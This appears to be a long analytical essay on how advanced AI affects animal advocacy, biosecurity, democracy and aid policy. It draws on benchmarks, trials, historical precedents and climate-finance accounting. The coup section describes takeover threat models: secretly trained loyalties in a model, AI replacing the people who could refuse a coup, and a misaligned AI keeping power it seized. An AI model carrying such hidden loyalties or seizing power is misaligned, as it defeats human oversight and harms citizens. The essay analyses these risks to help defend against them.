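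A model may also give a good answer and then abandon it. Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, tested seven models in about 1,088 conversations each. A user first asks something practical, such as which citrus-spray collar will stop a dog barking. The user then raises animal welfare directly and pushes back three times, for example by saying that most people don't agonise over such things. AI judges scored how well each model kept to its position, from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest average, 0.31. Models kept to their positions best on pets (0.60), followed by wild animals (0.52), farmed animals (0.46) and invertebrates (0.40). These scores may be too generous. When three experts marked 40 of Claude's conversations, their scores averaged 0.27 lower, though the experts also disagreed with one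 another.

Other tests measure what models do when they act for someone. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a travel agent's booking tools and 13 kinds of request. In one, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the choices include a bullfight and a flamenco show. An agent that chose at random would avoid harmful options 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the two worst avoided them 19% of the time.

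These results probably exaggerate the models' indifference, because the researchers designed each request so that the harmful option was the closest match. Nobody has tested what human travel agents would book. But the models' scores rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points when their instructions described the employer as a company that favours trips that are good for people, animals and places.

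*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tests whether AI models will use extra fuel to avoid driving over animals. Nine models each ran two tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units from a tank of about 200. The instructions said that the model's morality would count towards its score, but not that this included its treatment of animals. GPT-5.6 Terra hit 0.4% of the animals and GPT-4o mini hit 98.8%.

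Small changes to the instructions greatly changed how many animals the models drove over. When the researchers removed the mention of morality, all six reasoning models they compared drove over at least 84% of the animals. When they kept the mention but added four short points about how the tractor works, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect.

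The tests also give conflicting results. In the conversations, models defended wild animals more firmly than farmed ones, but in the tractor test every model killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, perhaps because it treated livestock as the farmer's property. Of the four models that took both the travel test and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on travel and worst on tractors. A campaigner who ranked AI companies by a single benchmark could easily praise the wrong one.

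### Company guidelines

Campaigners can also ask companies to mention animals in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's guidelines already do so, according to CaML. But in an early version of the travel test, CaML found that Claude models avoided the harmful option only about 32% of the time. Adding one sentence about the welfare of sentient beings to the models' instructions raised this to about 80%. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that the model's behaviour might not always reflect the document.

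*CompassionBench*, a Faunalytics post by CaML's researchers, attributes more influence to guidelines. Claude Opus 4.5 came last in their public ranking and Opus 4.6 came first. They attribute the improvement to a new instruction about not harming animals. They may be right, but the two models probably differ in many other ways.

Campaigners can also work through regulation. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risk to non-human welfare among the risks developers should consider, though it doesn't require any particular test.

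### Would compassion training pass two tests?

CaML wants companies to go further and train models to be compassionate. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used an AI to write thousands of fictional documents, such as institutional reports. In these documents, AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals, and concern for welfare goes together with good results. The documents never state that the model ought to care. The researchers hope the model will learn to associate being a good assistant with being compassionate, and apply that association in situations the documents don't cover.

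DiGiovanni, the philosopher who doubts that anyone can knowingly improve the long-run future, separates two questions about any attempt to improve the future. The first, outcome robustness, is whether the intended change would be good overall. The second, implementation robustness, is whether the action would bring about that change without side effects that outweigh it. People who study AI and animals have started to use these questions as tests.

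Compassion training is meant to make advanced AI give more weight to animals. Vaintrob and West think this would probably be good, but less obviously than advocates assume. If animal farming were going to end anyway because it was no longer profitable, an AI with fixed beliefs about how hens should live might keep farms running to house hens properly. Strong values instilled early could also get in the way if AI later helped people improve their moral views. Or the values might hardly matter because competition decides the outcome, just as farmers who care about animals struggle to run cruelty-free farms when competitors undercut them.

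Vaintrob and West are more hopeful about general values than about specific rules for hens. This view favours CaML's documents, which are meant to encourage compassion in general. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that the trained model showed more compassion towards humans, even though the documents hadn't covered it. So the proposal passes the first test fairly well, if AI values will influence how animals live.

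It does worse on the second. A small model trained on the documents scored 77% on ANIMA, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison wasn't equal, because the first was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text. More seriously, the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, and every commercial model goes through this kind of training.

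The kind of later training matters too. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) started from a similar model that scored 60% on 30 English questions. It scored 65% after training on computer code but only 36% after training to be a helpful assistant. With reinforcement learning, another standard method, scores on a larger multilingual set were 30% after coding and 15% after helpfulness training. Companies sell helpful assistants, so they can't leave that training out. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues cite more encouraging work at Anthropic, in which training on invented documents improved a model's behaviour both in conversation and when it acted as an agent.

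Even if compassion survived in one model, it would have to carry over to the next. That could happen if companies reused the same documents or used today's models to write training data for later ones. But they might also switch methods, or remove the training if customers complained that a model wouldn't explain how to cook veal.

The side effects are also uncertain. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no loss of ability or safety on standard tests, and CaML says its training makes models gentler rather than turning them into the "ardent vegans" that some AI companies fear. But Harris worries that clumsy campaigning could alienate AI researchers or provoke a public backlash. Meat producers could also lobby for their own values. Since models' answers about animals are already fairly humane, such a contest could make them worse.

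Compassion training doesn't yet pass the second test for transformative AI. Companies could still use it to change how their current models behave, which would bring benefits quickly and wouldn't depend on later systems. The benefit in travel would be limited, because harmful wildlife tourism affects an estimated 550,000 wild animals at most, a tiny number compared with those on farms. AI systems that plan menus or buy food for canteens could affect far more, but the travel benchmark doesn't cover those tasks.

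## How are biosecurity and the defence of democracy changing?

AI mostly changes the conditions in which a malaria programme or an animal charity works. In biosecurity (preventing dangerous outbreaks and protecting people against them) and the defence of democracy, it also changes the threat. A tool that does skilled work for anyone who controls it can help someone start an epidemic or take over a government. Both fields also have to prepare in advance, because there isn't time to build a stockpile of respirators in the week of an outbreak or to write a constitution during a coup.

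These are probably the main reasons both fields have moved further towards the transition view than global health or animal welfare. Biosecurity had a head start because some of its largest funders were already funding AI safety. Democracy organisations have started working on AI too, but many see it as a stronger form of a problem they already had.

### Does AI help people misuse biology?

Misusing biology has always required knowledge and practical skill that few people have, and AI could supply some of the knowledge. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a recent international expert consensus that better models are lowering the expertise needed for misuse. The same abilities could help defenders design vaccines, notice unusual outbreaks sooner and fix weaknesses in the checks on people who order synthetic DNA. But most defences have to reach millions of people, and AI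 speeds up design more than it speeds up manufacturing and delivery.

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices, with very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. They spent eight weeks on a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit. When all the tasks were pooled, the best estimate was that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40%, but the plausible range ran from a 26% reduction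 to a 162% increase.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from results like these that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, where lack of hands-on skill is still a significant barrier.

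That barrier may be lower than the laboratory trial suggested. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the think tank RAND reviewed the trial's records. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the 2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might find a larger effect. The original result is therefore weak evidence about current models.

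Trained scientists might also misuse AI. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its model Claude for worrying biological research. The physician Céline Gounder points out in *Anthropic report* (2026) that the company stepped in voluntarily and that no law would have stopped the users. Studies of novices can't measure this danger, because trained scientists already have much of the skill that the trial's volunteers lacked.

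In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, introduces his review of how far biosecurity tests of AI are from estimating real-world risk. His *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and run experiments from requests in ordinary language. Laboratories like this could open useful research to more people and also make risky work easier. But humans built and supplied this one, and Turner notes that its developers haven't shown that a novice could use it to do anything dangerous.

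Quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). The evidence so far justifies preparing for a greater danger, but it doesn't show that AI has already made an attack easy.

### Defences against any pathogen

Coefficient Giving says it wants to spend more on biosecurity, and faster, because AI could lower the barriers to making new biological weapons. Another reason is its concern that well-meaning scientists might create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. It expected to give more than $100 million in 2026.

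Much of what the team wants to fund would work against any pathogen. An attacker could choose among a huge number of pathogens, but any of them would have to enter the body, and many of the most dangerous would travel through the air. A good respirator filters out an unknown virus about as well as a familiar one. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving asks for cheap protective equipment, air filters and disinfectants that people could deploy quickly and on a large scale. One sample project would test whether household textiles could replace the filters in home-made air cleaners. Coefficient Giving has already supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for essential workers.

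Early detection can also work against any pathogen, because laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything spreading unusually without knowing in advance what it is. But Coefficient Giving places both early detection and ultraviolet light that disinfects the air in occupied rooms outside its core priorities, and warns applicants that it is much less likely to fund either.

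A simple calculation can show whether these defences were justified before AI. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a severe natural pandemic and a 0.5% chance of an engineered one, and that AI raises the second figure to 2%. These numbers are invented. If a defence is worth more the more likely it is to be needed, AI affects three kinds of defence differently:

| Defence | Yearly chance of needing it before AI | With AI | Change in value |
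|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines for known natural threats | 2% | 2% | None |
| Respirators and clean air | 2.5% | 4% | 60% higher |
| Checks against deliberate misuse | 0.5% | 2% | Four times as high |

On these figures, respirators and clean air already had most of their value before AI. COVID spread through the air and hospitals ran short of masks, so the case for a stockpile was strong in 2020. AI is a reason to build a bigger one sooner. AI adds much more to the value of work that helps only against deliberate misuse, such as testing the safeguards on AI models.

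Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, attributes more than 99% of the existential risk from biology to engineered threats. If a funder cares mainly about human extinction and so gives natural pandemics little weight, AI makes respirators and clean air about four times as valuable too.

One objection is that these priorities neglect natural outbreaks and basic public health. Air filters do not prevent cholera, which spreads through water, or malaria, which mosquitoes carry. Coefficient Giving's call is for work against engineered threats, and even the few sequencing projects it might fund are meant to detect engineered pathogens early. Yet an ordinary nurse would probably be the first person to see a victim of an engineered disease, and many clinics lack the staff and tests to recognise even familiar diseases.

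The objection is right about what the biosecurity team values, but the call isn't evidence that anyone cut spending on natural diseases. Coefficient Giving pays for malaria nets and vaccines from a separate programme, which is also growing. A health ministry with a single budget faces a harder choice. Malaria will certainly kill people next year and an engineered pandemic probably won't happen, so a poor country would have good reason to hire nurses before it stockpiled respirators.

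### Taking power with fewer people

Soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups*, published by Forethought in 2025, that AI could remove this protection. The danger would develop in four steps:

1. Armies, government departments and AI companies replace many of their staff with AI systems that work faster and cost less.
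2. A few people gain control of those systems. A president might order AI that obeys only the president, an engineer might secretly train a loyalty into a model, or a company's executives might keep its most capable models for themselves.
3. The group uses the AI for work that once required thousands of willing people, such as planning, surveillance, hacking and fighting.
4. Citizens strike and officials resign, but the new rulers no longer depend on their labour.

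Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom has an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about 1% (0.8^20). If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the other five all agree is about 33%. Real commanders watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so 1% is probably too low. Plotters would still gain from having fewer people to persuade.

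The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* treats one kind of AI-enabled coup as a near-term threat. Past coups have often succeeded with few troops and good timing, as long as other forces didn't intervene. Once armies rely on autonomous weapons, a group with very capable hacking tools might disable or take over enough of them to stop the rest of the army from intervening. Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws at scale, makes the hacking more plausible. Such a coup would still require armies to have deployed autonomous weapons widely, so governments can reduce the risk by limiting how much they rely on those weapons.

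80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists other precautions. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law, and could let auditors check the systems for secret loyalties. Companies could give legislatures access to the same models as the executive, and governments could protect whistleblowers. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

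Critics doubt that AI would give anyone such an advantage. If AI doesn't speed up AI research much, rival companies and countries will have models of similar ability, and voters, courts and the press will defend the power they have. Plotters would also have to trust their AI. As a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out, people who let AI seize power for them would find it hard to stop a misaligned AI from keeping it. This might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could go ahead and lose control of the AI, which would be at least as bad for everyone else.

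Some critics worry more about the remedies than about the risk itself. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for a company executive to seize power, but might make it easier for a president. Commenters also feared that leaders would use safeguards as a pretext for installing allies. 80,000 Hours adds that publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a scramble in which each side tries to do so because it expects the other to. For now it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. Audits and transparency rules seem the safest first measures, because they would be of little use to a would-be dictator.

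Precautions against coups can also conflict with biosecurity. If only one company had models capable of advanced biology, fewer people could misuse them, but that company would become more powerful. Sharing the models widely would have the opposite effects. Giving access to many vetted users, including public health agencies and legislators' own experts, would limit both risks, but whoever decided which users qualify would also gain power.

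### Losing influence without a coup

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it. States and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, a company that keeps human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that waits for human officials falls behind its rivals. Tax revenue comes increasingly from companies that own AI, so governments have more reason to please those companies than to educate or consult citizens.

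Changes in one area make the others worse. People with less income have less influence on politicians, who then do less to protect their incomes. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, and this material could persuade them that it's sensible to hand more decisions to AI. Each step may look reasonable to whoever takes it, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans could permanently lose control of their future. They argue that aligning each AI with its developer's intentions wouldn't prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition.

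Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on coups, replied with rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that wages could disappear, but points out that people would still own the companies and machines. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and returns on property 40%. If AI does all the work and AI systems own nothing, property owners receive 100%. Humans as a group lose no income, but anyone who lived on wages now depends on the owners or the state. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people. He guesses that all humans losing power despite AI being aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

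He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control, since they could ask a truthful AI where events were heading and agree on limits with one another. Defenders of the hypothesis answer that people can keep formal power after losing real power. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say over how the government spends them. This example only partly supports their case, because English kings gave up most of their power after a civil war, an execution and a revolution, so the change was hardly gradual or unnoticed.

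For someone who owns no property, it makes little difference whether a few people hold the power she has lost or nobody does, but the distinction matters more for deciding what to do. Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have capable AI to help them respond. Waiting is reasonable for the later stages but riskier for measures that depend on public pressure, because the public may have less influence by then.

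Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs form unions, vote for new parties, boycott products and sometimes riot. These reactions could begin long before AI can replace most workers, since people act on expectations as well as events. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks that it, and not only AI itself, may cause some of the most serious disruption.

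His argument gives us reason to think that people are less likely to lose power gradually without protest, but it doesn't show that protesters would win, or that what they won would be good for democracy. Frightened voters might support a strong leader who promised to control AI, and so make a coup easier.

### What democracy organisations have changed

Most established organisations began with more familiar problems. In 2024 the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, published *Leveraging AI for Democracy*, in which essays by Campagnucci and Miller presented AI largely as a tool for supporters of democracy. Amnesty International and the Atlantic Council now work with technologists on software that detects malicious uses of AI. California's state government uses AI in its Engaged California programme to help it understand residents' comments on policy.

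In *AI and Democracy*, George and Klaus (2026) mapped this work for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They grouped AI's effects into elections, public deliberation, government services, and social cohesion and rights, and found the projects "diverse, fragmented, and boutique". Research on the threats was also scattered. The Living Library describes a new public database that combines ten frameworks for classifying those threats.

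In a 2025 Carnegie survey of Californians, 57% were very concerned about the effect of fake content on elections, and only 8% were very confident that they could recognise it. But in 2024, when much of the world held elections, AI did less damage than many had feared. Romania was a serious exception. A court there annulled the first round of a presidential election after a reported Russian operation that used AI along with other digital tools. George and Klaus stress that technology doesn't undermine elections by itself, and that barriers to voting and weak electoral institutions may still be more serious threats.

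Many people in the field resist treating AI as a new kind of danger. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026), a report for the Packard Foundation, draws on interviews with 40 funders, researchers and advocates in 2025. The interviewees mostly described AI as speeding up existing problems, such as inequality, distrust of institutions and the political influence of large companies. They wanted to know who owns the chips, data and computing power, and whose interests those owners serve. Few of them supported the current American government and none came from venture capital, so the interviews represent only part of the field.

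This view leads to different priorities. Suppose a state uses AI to decide who receives disability benefits, and the system wrongly rejects thousands of people. An advocate who regards AI as a tool of existing power would demand a right of appeal and sue under civil rights law. A researcher worried about coups might think the case distracts from the few companies building the most capable models. Shevin and colleagues suggest asking in each case whether AI has intensified an old harm or created a new one. Existing laws may be enough if AI automates discrimination or helps a monopoly, but systems that can persuade or coordinate on their own at scale may need new kinds of oversight.

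Funders focused on present harms and those focused on future harms already agree on some policies. Both have reason to support independent audits, limits on government surveillance and rules that require AI companies to disclose what their systems can do. The report recommends that they work together on these policies without first settling which harms are worse.

They still disagree about deadlines. If AI only speeds up old problems, an antitrust case that takes eight years to win is worth bringing. If citizens' influence depends partly on work that machines will soon do, citizens need to secure their rights in law while governments and employers still need their work, and eight years may be too long. Better data on how fast employers are replacing staff would help settle the question, but the interviewees said most of the available figures come from the AI companies themselves.

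## What do the nuclear age and climate policy show about changes that touch every field?

Twice since 1945, influential people have argued that a single change affected so much that everyone had to rethink their work. Scientists said this about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, and governments and aid agencies have more recently said something similar about climate change. The scientists mostly tried to change how people thought, whereas the aid agencies added climate to forms, labels and spending targets, which left records that researchers could check.

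### What the atomic scientists asked for

In August 1945 the magazine editor Norman Cousins published an essay called "Modern Man is Obsolete". The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* describes it as the start of a decade of urgent debate. In May 1946 Albert Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans, in which he wrote, "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking" (quoted in Open Culture's *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video*, 2023). In the longer text given in Today in Science History's *Nationwide Quotes*, he also asked for $200,000 at once, more than $3 million in today's money, for a national campaign to persuade people that humanity needed a new type of thinking to survive.

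Earlier that spring, Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and others had contributed to the short book *One World or None*. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to New York. The title expressed the choice the contributors saw between international control of atomic energy and destruction.

Einstein went further and wanted a world government with power over all military matters. He thought one American, one Briton and one Russian should negotiate its constitution. Time's *Einstein on Politics* records that he had no hope of creating this government gradually, because the United States would keep the bomb secret in the meantime without convincing anyone of its reasons. Other scientists replied that the only secret was the manufacturing process, which couldn't stay secret for long.

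By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were both building hydrogen bombs. That July the philosopher Bertrand Russell published *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Union of Concerned Scientists), which Einstein had endorsed shortly before he died. Other leading scientists, including Max Born and Linus Pauling, also signed it. The signatories asked people to set aside their loyalties and think of themselves as members of a species in danger. They thought arms control treaties might be useful, but they called for an end to war itself because they believed governments would ignore the treaties once a war began.

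### What changed after 1945

Military strategy changed most. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces had existed mainly to win wars and would now have to exist mainly to prevent them, and the nuclear powers came to plan around deterrence. Diplomats took on new work, including a test ban in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. Governments became the main funders of physics. Some philanthropists also got involved, such as the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the first of the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met. Arms Control Wonk's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* credits the manifesto with helping to bring about these conferences.

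No world government was formed. Even a more modest American plan of 1946, which would have put the most dangerous atomic work under an international authority, soon failed. The signatories mostly got the arms control they had considered insufficient, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People still disagree about how much of that is due to deterrence, treaties or luck.

People working on health and development kept their own priorities. In 1958, three years after the manifesto, a Soviet deputy health minister proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union and the United States both supplied the campaign while they pointed missiles at each other, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Vaccinators didn't reorganise their work around the bomb, though Cold War rivalry did influence which countries received aid.

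People in fields such as vaccination were right not to change their work because of nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would have wrecked a vaccination campaign, but without a war, nuclear weapons made almost no difference to it. Vaccinators could have done little differently in either case. Even if the chance of nuclear war was 1% a year, a benefit due in ten years kept about 90% of its expected value (0.99^10).

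So Einstein could be right about the stakes but wrong that everyone needed to think differently. The risk of an AI catastrophe is similar, in that it calls for specialists, while other people may only need to discount distant benefits slightly. But even without a catastrophe, AI could overwhelm drug regulators with new medicines or take export jobs from a poor country. Health and finance ministries can prepare for these changes, and the nuclear precedent gives them no reason to carry on as before.

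### How aid agencies mainstream climate

Climate change is a closer precedent for advanced AI than the nuclear age is, because it affects ordinary decisions, such as where to build a clinic or which seeds to plant. Aid agencies responded with mainstreaming, which requires every department to consider an issue instead of leaving it to a specialist unit.

As a first screen, World Bank staff who propose a project have to say whether it fits the country's climate commitments and whether they could achieve the same aim with lower emissions (Kenny 2025, *Do Climate Targets Affect Lending at the World Bank?*). They may also recalculate the project's economic return with a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide.

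Donor governments then label their projects with Rio markers, a scoring system developed through the OECD. *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) explains that a project scores 2 if climate is its principal objective, meaning the donor wouldn't have funded it otherwise. It scores 1 if the donor had other main reasons but designed or adjusted the project to help with climate, and 0 if climate wasn't an objective. The OECD meant the markers to track mainstreaming, but most governments now base their reports of climate spending on them.

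Suppose a donor spends $10 million on schools, including $1 million for roofs that can survive stronger storms, and scores the project 1. The marker covers the whole project, so the database shows $10 million of climate-related aid. In its report to the United Nations, the donor counts a percentage of this that it chooses itself, typically between 30% and 50%, or $3–5 million. The World Bank counts only the part of an investment that helps with climate, so it would report about $1 million for the same schools.

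Some agencies add a spending target. In 2023 the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, promised that climate finance would make up 45% of its funding by 2025, replacing a target of 35%. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in a Carbon Brief *Q&A* that the Bank reached 48%. But on 29 June 2026 the Bank announced that it would "retire" the goal, according to The Straits Times' *World Bank to drop climate lending goal* (2026). The United States had demanded this, with support from Russia and Saudi Arabia. World Resources Institute's *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan* (2026) notes that a bloc of nearly 100 countries wanted to keep climate finance commitments.

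The Bank kept the rest of its climate plan and will still report its climate finance. Its fund for the poorest countries keeps its own 45% target until 2028. The World Bank's *2026 - Climate Finance Update* (2026) puts climate finance at $48 billion for the year to June 2026, or 44% of the World Bank Group's commitments. The goal was in force for all but the last days of that year, so the figure doesn't show what will happen without it.

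### Do the labels mean anything?

Weikmans and colleagues read the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as helping countries adapt to climate change in 2012. They found no explicit adaptation aim in 66% of them, and could confirm only $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors had claimed for adaptation. The rejected projects included the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. They confirmed only about one in nine of the labels with a score of 1, a much smaller share than for labels with a score of 2.

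This was a harsh test, because many descriptions were very short and donors' staff may have known more than they wrote down. In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) trained a language model on the 2017 audit to work out how much that matters. The model scored 46,280 projects that five large donors had marked as adaptation between 2010 and 2019, and gave 75% of them a lower score than the donor had.

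The charity CARE had already asked experts to check 117 projects using much fuller documents. The experts lowered 22% of the scores on those projects, while the model lowered 54%. Borst and colleagues used this difference to correct their estimated error rate for all 46,280 projects, which fell from 75% to 32%, with a plausible range of 20% to 48%. CARE Denmark's *Creative accounting* (2024) cites a higher figure from CARE's own study, 40% over-reporting across 111 projects, presumably because that figure is a share of money rather than of projects. By the corrected estimate, most labels were right, but an error rate of about a third is too high for anyone who wants to know what donors spent.

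Some of the errors were probably honest. Many of the projects that Weikmans and colleagues rejected were environmental projects with no link to adaptation, and staff with little climate training may have confused the two. But Weikmans and colleagues also cite a study that found more mislabelling where governments faced more political pressure to act on climate, for example from green parties in parliament.

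The World Bank's more careful method also had problems. *What Counts as Climate?* (Núñez-Mujica, Ramachandran and Morris, 2023) examined 2,554 projects in the Bank's climate portfolio. The Bank had classed 2,047 of these as reducing emissions, but for several hundred it didn't explain how they would. The Center for Global Development's *The World Bank and Climate Projects* mentions teacher training in Guyana and automated payments to civil servants in Afghanistan. It also reports that 825 of 925 later projects that listed their themes carried a climate tag, so the tag does little to identify the projects that are about climate.

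### Did the target change what the Bank funded?

Kenny found few signs that the target had changed the Bank's lending, which would have made the mislabelling matter less. The share of World Bank projects with any money for adaptation rose from 7% in 2010 to 86% in 2021, but mostly through projects in which climate was a small component. The sectors that matter most for climate (energy, transport, farming and water) fell from 43% of the Bank's commitments in 2015 to 37% in 2024.

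Kenny also read the appraisals of 50 projects. No project as a whole depended on the carbon price for approval, although parts of a few may have. In Eswatini, for example, an upgrade to the electricity grid was worth its cost only if the Bank counted the emissions it would save. The Bank may also drop dirty projects before appraisal, which outsiders can't see. Kenny concludes that the focus on climate had some effect at the margin, but he thinks the Bank mostly funded low-carbon technology that was also the cheapest choice.

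Vinod Thomas, who used to run the World Bank's evaluation group, puts more weight on targets in *The significance of the World Bank's climate retreat* (2026). He accepts that an institution can meet a target through creative accounting without changing anything. But he argues that targets help an institution deliver what it says it cares about, and gives the Bank's lending for COVID vaccines as an example. The Bank now says it will integrate climate into its projects rather than treat it separately, which in his experience is usually "code for returning to business as before".

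Kenny's evidence shows that the target changed how the Bank labeled its lending much more than it changed the lending itself, but Thomas may be right that the Bank will do even less without the target. The Bank's lending over the next few years will be a fairly good test of that prediction.

### Was the money new?

In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change, and described the money as "new and additional". They reached that amount in 2022, two years late. By 2024 the annual total was $136.7 billion (Weise, 2026, *Rich countries meet climate aid goal*).

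How much climate finance was additional depends on the baseline. Center for Global Development's *Has the $100 Billion Climate Goal Been Reached?* estimates that climate finance came to $106.8 billion in 2022, while all climate and development finance together had grown by only $67.2 billion since 2009. At most 63% of the climate money can have been new, and the rest must have come from existing aid. Total finance slipped from 0.45% to 0.44% of donors' national income, so by that measure donors made no extra effort. The strictest test counts only money beyond what rich countries had already committed to give in aid. CARE International's *That's not new money* estimates that 6% of the climate finance from 2011 to 2018 met that test.

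In *Where has the money come from to finance rising climate ambition?*, Miller, Roger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the increase in climate finance had diverted existing aid from uses such as schools and clinics. In data on 38 sectors from 2009 to 2019, they found no systematic cuts in health, education or any other sector. Most of the growth in climate finance came from energy and transport, where total spending was fairly flat but donors counted more of it as climate finance.

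They distinguish three things that could be behind such a change, and each could happen with AI.

| What donors do | Climate example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Repurpose: move money to a new objective | Cut a literacy programme to pay for a wind farm | Cut a literacy programme to pay for AI safety research |
| Realign: keep the objective, change the method | Build a solar plant instead of a gas plant | Replace some textbooks with an AI tutor that has done well in trials |
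| Rebadge: change only the label | Count a road that was already in the budget as climate aid | Rename an old laptop scheme "AI readiness" |

Only repurposing takes help away from the people who would have received it. Realigning can be an improvement. Joe Thwaites, a climate finance specialist quoted in *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by 'relabelling existing aid'* (Gabbatiss, 2024), says this about money that moves from fossil fuels to clean energy.

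Still, other fields may have lost out even though their aid wasn't cut. Aid grew over the decade, and without the climate promise some of that growth might have gone to education, where donors' spending stayed flat. The data also stop in 2019. The Center for Global Development found that government-to-government aid, excluding support for Ukraine and the cost of hosting refugees, fell in 2022 while the climate part of it rose. That looks more like climate spending displacing other aid, though one unusual year can't establish a trend.

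### When a duty belongs to everyone

Aid agencies had tried mainstreaming before, with gender equality. Governments adopted gender mainstreaming at a United Nations conference in Beijing in 1995, and most agencies soon had a policy on it. In 2012 the African Development Bank's evaluators reviewed 26 evaluations of these efforts and found that senior managers had seldom kept mainstreaming a priority for long. Staff who ignored the policy usually faced no consequences, and the specialists meant to help them had too little money and too few people.

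Many agencies also tracked results so poorly that the evaluators could say little about whether women were better off. These failures of management don't show that the idea can't work, but they suggest that a duty given to everyone tends to be neglected unless a particular manager has to answer for it.

### What this suggests for AI

Climate mainstreaming had the most effect where staff already faced decisions that climate considerations could change. An energy team must choose between gas and solar, and an engineer must decide how high to build a sea wall. A team that automates payroll has no such decision, so a climate form only adds paperwork. Funders who want to integrate AI into their work could therefore start with decisions that a forecast about AI might reverse, such as whether to pay for more drug candidates or more places to test them, and leave many other programmes unchanged.

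Falling prices probably did more than any target to spread low-carbon energy. Once solar power became cheap, the low-carbon choice was often also the one that finance ministries wanted. AI tools that are cheap and work well should spread in the same way, without anyone requiring it. Preparing for AI's effects is harder because it costs money now and may turn out to be unnecessary. For example, a government might redesign its taxes in case wages fall, and then find that they don't. Mainstreaming has been least effective at getting people to accept such costs.

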